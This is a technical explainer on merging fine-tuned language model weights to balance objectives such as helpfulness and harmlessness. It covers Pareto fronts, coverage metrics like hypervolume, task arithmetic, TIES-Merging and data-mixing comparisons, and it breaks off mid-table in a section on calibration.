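# Model merging for conflicting objectives: one compromise model or a range of trade-offs

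## Objectives, trade-offs and merged weights

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks, all fine-tuned from the same starting model, into one network of the same size. Developers of language models sometimes use it to balance objectives, which are qualities they want a model to have, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and which can conflict. For example, one person who asks a chatbot about taking two medicines together may want a cautious answer, with warnings and advice to see a pharmacist, while another may want a full answer, with doses and mechanisms. One model may not be able to serve both people, because a maximally cautious answer can be less useful, as Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*.

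A developer can train a compromise model, which strikes one fixed balance for everybody, or offer a range of models that strike different balances. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once offered a coarse range, with separate modes for more precise, more balanced and more creative answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Merge and Guide* to motivate finer control. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue for a range because no single model can match everyone's preferences, and engineers who fix the balance before training make the choice for users. Tsoi and Dönmez qualify this, arguing that if two objectives reinforce each other, one well-trained model serves both and a dial between them offers "a false choice". Averaging weights can produce either a compromise or a range with little computation, so the dispute over which to offer is partly about what averaging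 can do.

### Tuning a model to an objective

A pretrained language model is a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to reproduce demonstration answers token by token. The data include no rejected answers, so the network isn't taught which of two passable answers people prefer.

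A reward model supplies that signal. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people (or another AI model) which answer is better on some quality, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. One reward model may score helpfulness and another harmlessness. These scores approximate what people want, and training can exploit their flaws. Most experiments on merging for conflicting objectives use small open models and count a model as better when a reward model gives it a higher score.

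Reinforcement learning then has the language model write answers, scores them, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Unchecked, this can push the model into strange text that happens to please the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting, and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, KL measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how strongly training penalises this difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the answer pairs without a separate reward model, and its β has the same role.

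Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only an update made of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses the weights W₀ + (α/r)BA, where r is the small inner dimension of B and A, and α is a scaling constant. The pair B and A is called an adapter. Adapters take little storage, so it is practical to keep many variants of a model. Tsoi and Dönmez average adapters tensor by tensor. Averaging the Bs and the As separately gives a different result from averaging the products BA, because multiplying the averages produces cross terms between one model's B and another's A.

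### Dominance and the Pareto front

With two objectives, every model has two scores, so models can't always be ranked from best to worst. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model scoring 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness dominates one scoring (0.7, 0.5), and nobody who cares about these two qualities has a reason to pick the second model. Neither of two models scoring (0.7, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.9) dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the user. The Pareto front is the set of scores of all models that no attainable model dominates. If the objectives never conflict, the front is a single point.

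Nobody knows the true front of a real application because, as Rame and colleagues concede, better data, a better algorithm or a better starting model could make higher scores attainable on every objective at once. They therefore define the front relative to a training procedure and compare merged models with models trained under the same procedure. A finding that some method "reaches the front" usually means only that it reaches the front for a given training procedure. Comparing whole sets of models requires another measure, such as hypervolume, the area or volume of score space that a set dominates.

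Users express their preferences as preference weights μ, non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A user with μ = (0.8, 0.2) values a point of helpfulness four times as much as a point of harmlessness. This assumes that points on the two scales are comparable, which separately trained reward models don't guarantee.

### Adding weights together

Take n models with weights θ₁ to θₙ, all fine-tuned from a starting model with weights θ₀. The basic merge is

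θ = Σ λᵢθᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the merging coefficients, usually non-negative and summing to 1. Each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the weights in the same position in the old ones. The merged model costs no more to run than any single ingredient.

The merge is often easier to work with when written in terms of task vectors. The task vector of model i is its fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. When the coefficients sum to 1, Σ λᵢθᵢ equals θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ, so averaging the models is the same as adding a scaled-down copy of each model's changes to the shared starting weights. In this form, the coefficients need not sum to 1 and can be negative. For example, the thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes subtracting the task vector of a model tuned on toxic text, which makes the starting model less toxic.

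The preference weights μ describe how much a user values each objective, while the coefficients λ set how the models' weights are mixed. Valuing two objectives equally doesn't determine which mixture will satisfy that preference. Some methods set λ = μ, the best known being rewarded soups, which averages single-objective models on demand, but this is a guess about how model weights affect behaviour.

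A network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so it is not obvious that averaging weights should work. For two networks trained separately from scratch, the average is typically useless. One reason is that the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units, along with the connections into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with n units has n! such orderings, so two networks could have learned the same function with their units in different orders. Averaging their weights position by position would then blend unrelated features.

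Fine-tuning from a shared start avoids most of this trouble. Pretraining has already given each unit a role, and fine-tuned copies tend to keep it. They also stay close together. Song and Zheng (2026), in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the midpoint of two models:

loss(midpoint) − average loss of the two ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

L measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance between the models cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. Nobody has a useful value of L for a large language model, so the bound shows why closeness helps but can't be used to calculate how close the models need to be.

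Averaging two fine-tuned models is safe when they have linear mode connectivity, meaning that models on the straight line between them do at least as well as the interpolated scores of the endpoints. The idea comes from an experiment by Frankle and colleagues (2020), which Crisostomi describes. They trained two copies of a network from the same checkpoint, changing only the random order and augmentation of the data, and then measured the loss along the line between the trained copies. The loss barrier is the rise above the average loss of the endpoints. It was practically zero for copies that split off after an early phase of shared training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) infers that language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model should also be linearly connected, because they share all of pretraining. This is plausible, but Frankle's copies were trained for the same objective,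 while models tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness are trained for different ones.

Measurements on fine-tuned models mostly support the inference, with exceptions. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between LoRA-tuned language models grew with the length of fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overtrained ones, which the paper attributes to LoRA's narrow updates keeping the models in one region. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that a large learning rate can break the connection, in some cases leaving a fine-tuned model no longer linearly connected even to the pretrained model it came from. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes poor merges to single-objective models drifting out of their shared region during independent training. Because of these exceptions, connectivity should be checked for each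 set of models to be merged. According to Song and Zheng, why pretrained models connect as well as they do is still an open theoretical question.

### Three uses of merging

Developers merge models for three purposes that the literature often discusses together, and success at one is weak evidence about another.

Someone who fine-tunes a model ten times on one task with different settings would ordinarily keep the best run and discard the rest. Model soups, a method from 2022, averages their weights instead. A uniform soup is the plain average of all the runs. A greedy soup adds a run only if the validation loss falls, and in the original experiments on image models it beat both the uniform soup and the best individual run. The runs are all trained for the same objective, so merging them involves no trade-off between objectives.

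Developers may also merge models tuned for tasks with different prompts. Crisostomi mentions combining a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese. Such merges lose something because one set of weights has to hold two sets of changes, which can interfere. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) therefore treats the capabilities as conflicting objectives, with no single merge expected to be best on all of them. But the conflict comes only from sharing weights. A request for a sorting function and a request for a translation need separate answers, and a developer with both specialists could send each prompt to the right one. More capacity also helps. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wide enough network with a separate output for each task can reach the best loss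 on every task at once, so the Pareto front collapses to a point.

Finally, developers merge models tuned for several objectives that apply to the same response. The question about the two medicines gets one answer, and the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model both score it. If leaving out the doses raises one score and lowers the other, extra capacity can't remove the conflict, and sending the prompt to a specialist requires first deciding which quality matters more. Only this use of merging forces a choice about each answer. It also requires a way to adjust the balance on request, which most multi-task merging methods lack, so Xie and colleagues distinguish those methods from their own.

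### Weighted sums and the coin toss

The standard way to train for several objectives at once is scalarisation, which combines them into one number. The simplest version is the weighted sum Σ μᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is a model's average score on objective i. Training a separate model for each of many settings of μ gives a range of models. If all the weights are positive, a model that maximises the sum lies on the Pareto front, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum.

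The converse fails. Consider three models that a developer could obtain, with these scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at μ = (0.8, 0.2) | Sum at μ = (0.5, 0.5) | Sum at μ = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither the full model nor the cautious one dominates the middling model, because each is worse than it on one objective. Yet no weighted sum selects the middling model. Its sum is always 0.4, and for any μ the larger of the two weights is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme models always scores higher. Weighted sums find only points where the front bulges outwards, and the middling model lies where it curves inwards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each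 of two minerals to either of two richer sites with only one mineral each. No fixed pair of prices for the minerals can represent that preference.

Dents do occur outside invented examples. Hu and colleagues prove that for two-layer linear networks too narrow to fit every task, weighted sums in general miss part of the front, and the missed part tends to be the balanced one. The proof covers only the narrowest such networks and those one unit short of fitting everything, so it does not directly apply to language models. They also fitted 100,000 small linear models to data from a robot arm, each with a random weighting of three tasks. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where models are good at one or two tasks, and left much of the middle empty. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that weighted sums also miss solutions in small reinforcement-learning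 problems. It tests a partial remedy, the Chebyshev function, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With (1, 1) as the ideal and equal weights, the full and cautious models each have a worst shortfall of 0.5 and the middling model only 0.3, so the middling model has the better score. In the experiments, the Chebyshev function recovered several solutions that weighted sums had missed, though not all of them.

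The developer can do better than the middling model by keeping both the full model and the cautious model and tossing a coin to choose between them for each conversation. The average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the middling model's (0.4, 0.4). A biased coin that picks the full model with probability p gives (p, 1 − p), so the developer can reach every point on the straight line between the two models without further training. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows by induction that the return of a random mixture of two policies is exactly the weighted average of their returns. Hu and colleagues propose the same method to overcome their own negative result, since mixing fills in the dents in the front and lets weighted sums trace all of it.

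The coin toss improves average scores, but people read individual answers. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes users who benefit from average results over many runs from those who benefit from each outcome, and notes that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Suppose every answer from the three models gets exactly the scores in the table, and a reader values an answer at the lower of its two scores. Every answer from the middling model is then worth 0.4 to that reader, while every answer from the coin toss is worth nothing, because it is either reckless or useless. A reader who wants balance would therefore choose the middling model, even though the coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5).

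Experiments on merging nearly always report averages over many prompts, however, and for averages the coin toss sets the baseline. A merge of the full and cautious models that lands at (0.7, 0.7) has achieved something that random choice can't. One that lands at (0.4, 0.4) has, on average scores, done worse than not merging. Rame and colleagues build the comparison into their definition of linear mode connectivity, which requires for every objective k that

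Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

The right-hand side is the average score from picking model i with probability λᵢ. But the condition is stricter than beating the line. An equal merge that scored (0.8, 0.3) would fail it because 0.3 is below 0.5, yet it would still dominate (0.75, 0.25), which can be reached by choosing between the models with a biased coin.

Other definitions of connectivity are much weaker. Song and Zheng measure the barrier from the worse of the two endpoints. This hardly matters when both models are tuned for the same task, because the endpoints are about equally good. With conflicting objectives, the worse endpoint on each objective is the model tuned for the other one, which scores 0 in this example. A merge at (0.1, 0.1) would therefore pass the test on both objectives despite falling far below the line.

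## How coverage of a Pareto front is measured

Researchers can often use dominance to rank two models, but rarely to rank two sets of models. If one set contains a single balanced model and another contains two extreme ones, neither set dominates the other. Researchers therefore give each set a score for its coverage, meaning how much of the Pareto front it reaches and how widely its models spread along it. They use several such scores, which can rank the same sets differently.

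Three models might have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9). None dominates another. B could be a compromise model, while A and C together give a crude range of trade-offs.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of models dominates, is measured from a chosen reference point z:

HV(S) = volume of {q : z ≤ q ≤ s for some model s in S}.

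With two objectives, each model covers a rectangle that stretches from the reference point to the model's scores. The hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once.

With the reference point at (0, 0), the area that A, B and C cover together can be split into vertical strips. Between helpfulness 0 and 0.2, C's rectangle is the tallest, and the strip has area 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Between 0.2 and 0.6, B's is the tallest, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Only A's extends from 0.6 to 0.9, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is 0.48. The single compromise, B, covers more area alone (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) than the two extremes, A and C, cover together (0.18 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32).

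If one set dominates another, it always has the higher hypervolume, and *LEMUR* (2026) describes hypervolume as the only common measure with this property. Hypervolume also doesn't require knowing the true front, which is why *HM3* (2024), a paper on model merging, uses it.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on the reference point. From (−1, −1), B alone covers 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, while A and C cover 1.2 × 1.9 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 3.12, so the two extremes now score higher than B. Moving the reference point away adds a strip along each side of the region, and each strip extends as far as the set's best score on one objective, so high scores on single objectives count for more. The ranking flips at about (−0.07, −0.07), so even a small move can change which set scores higher.

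| Reference point | B alone | A and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.13, 0.13) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| (−1, −1) | 2.56 | 3.12 | 3.28 |

Li, Chen and Yao (2020) give a similar example in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*. With one reference point, two extreme points score 11 and four evenly spaced inner points score 19. With a more distant reference point, the extremes score 96 and the inner points 94. They recommend a distant reference point if the person choosing wants extremes, and report that the field has no agreed rule for setting it when nobody has stated a preference.

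Researchers commonly set the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst scores among the non-dominated models. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses this rule, and notes that a model outside the region set by the reference point adds nothing to the hypervolume. For A, B and C, the rule gives (0.13, 0.13), and B alone has more than twice the hypervolume of A and C together. If the comparison also includes another method, whose models score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the worst scores become 0 and the rule gives (−0.1, −0.1). A and C together then have a hypervolume of 0.51 to B's 0.49, although the three models are unchanged.

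Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the reference points and reward scales match. Hypervolumes within one paper may not be comparable either. *APEX* (2026), for example, uses three reference points for different comparisons. The choice of reference point also affects which models developers build when they select by hypervolume. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains candidate ingredients for a fifth of the planned steps and keeps the setting whose merges have the largest hypervolume.

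The number of models in each set also matters, because adding a model can't lower hypervolume, as *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (2025) notes when it defines a merged model's "gain". Merging can produce many models with little compute, which gives it an advantage over methods that need a training run for each model. In the question-answering experiments in *Bone Soups*, the fronts of directly trained models had two or three points, while those of the merged models had nine to eleven.

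A model can also increase the hypervolume while being worse than a random choice between existing models. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the previous section's full model (1, 0) and cautious model (0, 1) have a hypervolume of zero, because their rectangles have no area. Adding the middling model (0.4, 0.4) raises it to 0.16, even though choosing between the first two by coin toss gives better average scores, (0.5, 0.5). If the calculation included the average scores from every biased coin toss as well, the first two models alone would have a hypervolume of 0.5.

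Some papers instead report how much a set leaves uncovered, so lower is better. For example, A, B and C leave 0.52 of the unit square uncovered. *Multi-objective optimization of energy consumption and execution time* (2023), a paper on computer memory, subtracts a set's hypervolume from that of a reference set, so lower is better there too.

### Matching models to requests

Hypervolume depends only on which scores a set contains, so it would not change if a system gave the harmless model to everyone who asked for helpfulness and the helpful model to everyone who asked for harmlessness. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) similarly notes that a high hypervolume doesn't show whether a single request will get a good answer.

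The inner product does depend on who gets what. For a user with preference weights μ who receives a model with scores r, it is

IP = Σ μₖrₖ,

which researchers usually average over a grid of preferences. Suppose three users have weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), and receive A, B and C in that order. Their inner products are 0.83, 0.60 and 0.83, with an average of 0.75. If the first two users received each other's models, the average would drop to 0.66. The measure needs no reference point, but it is a weighted sum, so it can't represent a user who cares most about the worse of the two scores.

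The controllability score checks only the order of the results. For N requests it is

K = (1 / N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} 1[sign(μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ) = sign(rₖ(i) − rₖ(j)) for every k],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In words, K is the share of pairs in which the user who put more weight on an objective also got a higher score on it, for all objectives at once. When the three users receive A, B and C in order, all three pairs pass and K = 1. After the swap, the first user asks for more helpfulness than the second but gets 0.6 against 0.9, so that pair fails. The other two pairs still pass, and K = 2/3.

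A high score doesn't show that changing the requested trade-off has much effect. Models scoring (0.51, 0.49), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.49, 0.51) also get K = 1, although few users could tell them apart. A low score doesn't always show a fault either. If one request produces (0.8, 0.8) and another (0.7, 0.7), the pair fails whatever the two users asked for, because one model is better on both objectives. This will happen often when objectives barely conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) found many dominated points on a summarisation task and attributed this to two reward models that scored answers almost independently, which left little trade-off to trace.

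With three objectives, two users with different preferences may still put the same weight on one objective. Under the formula, the pair then passes only if their scores on that objective are exactly equal, which almost never happens. *Bone Soups* uses a grid of 66 preferences, and 660 of its 2,145 pairs share a weight, so without exact ties K can't exceed about 0.69. The controllability scores in its main tables are for two objectives, where this problem doesn't arise.

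*From Parameter to Representation* (2025) uses a measure that accounts for the size of the differences. It computes how far the merged model falls short of the specialist on each task, multiplies each shortfall by the user's weight for that task, and checks how close the products are to equal. If both specialists score 0.9, B falls short by 0.3 on each task, so it gets a perfect result for a user with equal weights. But a model scoring (0.1, 0.1) would too, so a separate measure of overall quality is still needed.

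### Gaps, counts and distances

Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring models along the front:

SP = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ ‖rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁‖².

A lower value means smaller gaps. A and B are 0.5 apart, as are B and C, so the sparsity is 0.25. *Panacea* (2024) also divides by the number of objectives, which would give 0.125 for the same models.

A front can also have small gaps because it is narrow. If N models are evenly spaced along a straight front of length L, the sparsity is (L / (N − 1))². Doubling the length with the same number of models therefore makes sparsity four times worse. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues warn about this problem for their fixed grid of preferences and treat sparsity as a secondary measure. The problem also appears in the *Bone Soups* results for helpfulness against harmlessness, where the method with the lowest hypervolume had the best sparsity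 (0.07) and the method with the highest had the worst (0.33).

Spacing measures how even the gaps are. Let dᵢ be the distance from model i to its nearest neighbour and d̄ the average of these distances. Then

spacing = √((1/N) · Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²),

and lower is again better. A, B and C have a perfect spacing of 0, because each is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour. So do four models at (0.90, 0.20), (0.89, 0.21), (0.21, 0.89) and (0.20, 0.90), which form two tight pairs with nothing in between. As Li and colleagues put it, spacing reflects uniformity and not spread.

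Counting the non-dominated models is simpler but no more reliable. Exact duplicates don't dominate each other, so copies can inflate the count. Adding a better model can also reduce the count. For example, adding one at (0.95, 0.95) to A, B and C cuts it from three to one. Li and colleagues suggest pooling all the methods' models and measuring each method's share of the combined front, with duplicates removed.

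Inverted generational distance measures how far the true front is from the models a method found. If R is a set of points on the true front,

IGD(S) = (1/|R|) · Σ_{r in R} min_{s in S} ‖r − s‖.

A value of zero means that the method found every point in R. The measure works when researchers can calculate the front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* uses it for a small treasure-hunting game with a known front, but not for a game whose front is unknown. Pooling the best models from all methods as a substitute for R is risky. Li and colleagues construct a case in which a clearly worse set gets a smaller distance because the pooled reference set includes two of its outlying points.

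### Reward scales and the missing true front

Distances also depend on the units of the rewards. *Panacea* reports that its own reward models and a public one differed in scale by a factor of five, and multiplies the smaller scores by five to match. Multiplying only the helpfulness scores in the example by five would change the spacing of A, B and C from 0 to 0.22. It would also change what a user with equal weights appears to want, from B (0.60 against 0.55 for A) to A (2.35 against 1.80 for B).

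Hypervolume is less sensitive to rescaling. Stretching one axis multiplies every set's area by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same if the reference point moves with the scores. Dominance and controllability depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't change at all. But flaws in the reward models affect every measure. When Lee and colleagues re-scored existing answers with reward models that no method had trained on, their own method stayed ahead, but one rival's front collapsed.

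The true Pareto front of a language model is unknown, so researchers compare against models trained directly at chosen preference weights. Lee and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama 2 7B, one for each setting they tested, and called them an "oracle". The name is too strong, because direct training can stop early or settle on a poor solution, and their own single model matched or exceeded the oracle's scores.

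### Whether anyone wants the points

None of these measures can show whether users want the trade-offs that a set covers. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses expected utility, which averages the inner product over an assumed distribution of preferences. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Most studies use an evenly spaced grid, which is convenient but doesn't reflect how many users hold each preference.

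The assumed distribution of preferences can affect expected utility more than the models do. If preferences are spread evenly and each user gets the model with the highest weighted sum for them, B is the best choice only for users who put between 3/7 and 4/7 of their weight on helpfulness, or one user in seven. Adding B to A and C then raises expected utility only from 0.725 to 0.729, although it raises hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), by half. If every user wanted an even balance, B alone would give them the same utility as the full set. Lee and colleagues also report the lowest weighted score across preferences, which is 0.6 both for B alone and for all three models together.

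Some users, or the developer, may require a minimum score that no weighted sum can express. Li and colleagues advise removing unacceptable options before calculating anything, since a software product that doesn't work is worthless however cheap it is. If a developer would never release a model scoring below 0.5 on either quality, only B is worth offering, because A and C fall short.

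## The case for one merged model

Developers usually merge skills that people use on different prompts, such as mathematics and code. These skills don't compete within a single answer, so there is little trade-off to adjust. If interference is also mild, meaning that one skill's changes to the weights do little harm to the others, one merged model can serve everybody. The developer then has one set of weights to choose, test and serve, and never has to ask users for preference weights.

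### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed adding task vectors to the starting model with a single scaling factor:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ.

With n vectors, λ = 1/n gives the plain average of the models, and a larger λ keeps more of each model's changes. The developer picks λ by testing on held-out data.

They tried this on image models tuned for eight tasks, including reading traffic signs and recognising satellite photos. Merges of two models kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. On the language model GPT-2 Large, subtracting a toxicity task vector cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

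The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, so adding one barely moved the model backwards along another. Adding it could still harm the other skill, because a move at right angles to that skill's task vector can change the network's answers on its prompts. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, 2023) identifies a stronger property, weight disentanglement, in which different directions in weight space control the network's behaviour on different inputs. A disentangled mathematics update would change answers about mathematics and leave translations alone. But disentanglement can't separate helpfulness from harmlessness when both updates are meant to change the same answer.

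### TIES-Merging

TIES-Merging, a method from 2023, tries to remove the interference that remains. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each parameter, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** For each parameter, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the starting weights.

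Take the task vectors (0.8, −0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.05, −0.7), and suppose that trimming keeps the two largest entries of each.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model 2, trimmed | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| TIES result (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Plain average, untrimmed | 0.7 | −0.025 | −0.1 |

The models agree on parameter 1, so TIES and plain averaging give the same result. They disagree on parameter 3, where plain averaging nearly cancels the two changes, while TIES keeps model 2's change at full strength and drops model 1's. When two models disagree, TIES always keeps the larger change, which is how *SimMerge* (2026) states the rule.

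This makes sense if model 1's change was incidental to its skill. If the changes conflict because one model is cautious and the other forthcoming, TIES keeps only the change from whichever model changed that parameter more. The merged value can also jump. If model 1's entry had been 0.75 instead of 0.5, the merged entry would have been +0.75 instead of −0.7. If a developer multiplied the vectors by λ₁ and 1 − λ₁ before the sign election, parameter 3 would change sign at λ₁ = 7/12. Across billions of parameters, the sign changes would happen at different values of λ₁, so the whole model might still change gradually.

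Researchers now mostly use both methods as baselines. DARE drops task-vector entries at random and scales up the rest. TSV-Merge treats each layer's change as a matrix, keeps its strongest directions, and adjusts them so that different models' directions don't overlap. *Resolving Interference (RI)*, by Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, adapts the models before merging so that the merged model's internal representations drift less from those of the individual models. Crisostomi shows that under standard assumptions a task vector approximates a gradient, the direction in which training would next move the weights. Adding task vectors is then roughly a step of joint training on all the tasks.

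### Merging against mixing data

A developer who wants one model can skip merging and fine-tune once on a mixture of data for all the objectives. If merging approximates this joint training, it is not obvious why it should produce a better model. But a merged model is easier to adjust, because changing the merging coefficients requires only arithmetic and another evaluation, while changing the data mixture requires another training run.

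Two papers with the same main title compare the approaches. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tuned Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, for safety and general usefulness in six languages. They merged a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data, and compared the merges with a model trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data. GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful and how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model. These are the results with DPO:

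| Model | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety mixture | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% |

SLERP, which blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, dominates the model trained on mixed data. The model trained only on safety data also dominates it, which suggests that the mixture was a weak baseline. The safety-only model dominates the linear and TIES merges too. Aakanksha and colleagues also tried several merging coefficients but only one ratio for mixing the data, so merging had more chances to produce a good result.

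TIES reduced harm by 10.4 points more than the mixture but lost 7.4 points of win rate. When the ingredients came from supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, TIES reduced harm by 11.4 points less than the mixture but gained 7.5 points of win rate. Sign election could cause this reversal if the safety model made the larger changes in one case and the general model in the other, but the experiments don't test this.

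In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested merging on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO, then compared three data-mixing methods against thirteen merging methods, including their own, RESM, which builds on TSV-Merge. They scored each method by its average percentage gain over the starting model on the three qualities. On Llama, the best data mixture gained 10.2%, RESM 15.0% and TIES only 0.5%. On Mistral, the best mixture gained 1.5% and RESM 3.4%. On each model, only four of the thirteen merging methods beat the best mixture, and only RESM and TSV-Merge did so on both models.

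On Llama, about three-quarters of RESM's gain in average score comes from harmlessness, which combines two benchmarks. The score on SaladBench, which tests safety, fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. The score on OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses acceptable questions, rose from 27.0 to 69.3. Harmlessness therefore improved because the merged model refused less readily, not because it was safer. RESM doesn't dominate the best mixture on either model, because it was less helpful on Llama (59.6 against 60.4) and less honest on Mistral (61.5 against 62.1).

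### Mixture-Trained Merging

*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* combines the two approaches by training each model on a mixture of data and then merging the models. Two failures of merging single-objective models motivate this method.

In the first, the researchers merged a mathematics model and a code model, both tuned from Qwen3-4B. As the code model's share grew, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from about 85% to below 50%. Much of this fall occurred because the code model alone scores only 54%. A merge of mathematics, code and instruction-following models with tuned coefficients scored 83.1%, against 84.4% for the mathematics model. This is good evidence that interference is mild.

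The second failure is harder to dismiss. The researchers merged a model that answers immediately with one that first reasons at length, hoping that users could choose either mode through the prompt. Instead, the merged model gave answers of similar length in both modes. Here both original models had learned to respond to the same kinds of question in different ways, so their changes affected the same inputs.

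The proposed method works in rounds:

1. Train one branch per objective from the current model. In the first round each branch sees data for its own objective only, and in later rounds it sees a mixture.
2. Merge the branches with many different coefficients and score each merge on every objective. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation picks which coefficients to try.
3. Promote the merge with the best average score, which becomes the starting model for the next round.
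4. For each branch, find the merge that does best on its objective without falling below a minimum on the others, and use those coefficients to set the branch's next data mixture.

The final promoted merge had the highest average score on both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, where TIES averaged 69.0 and 60.6. It used 70% to 75% of the training needed to produce the single-objective models. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers reused the data mixtures and coefficients found for Qwen3-4B. The resulting model averaged 37.5, compared with 34.1 for an equal merge of single-objective models and 33.4 for training on an equal mixture. It scored higher than the equal merge on code and instruction following but lower on mathematics, with 32.0 compared with 37.0.

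Each round therefore finds a range of trade-offs and promotes one based on its average score, so users don't choose for themselves. With the small model, someone who mainly wants strong mathematics performance would have preferred the equal merge.

### Merging to restore calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an instruction-following assistant, badly damages calibration. They tried to repair it by merging the two versions, giving the instruct model a share λ and the base model the rest. Their main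 experiments used SLERP, but linear merging gave nearly the same results. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they report:

| λ | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | Instruction following (IFEval) | Safety (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
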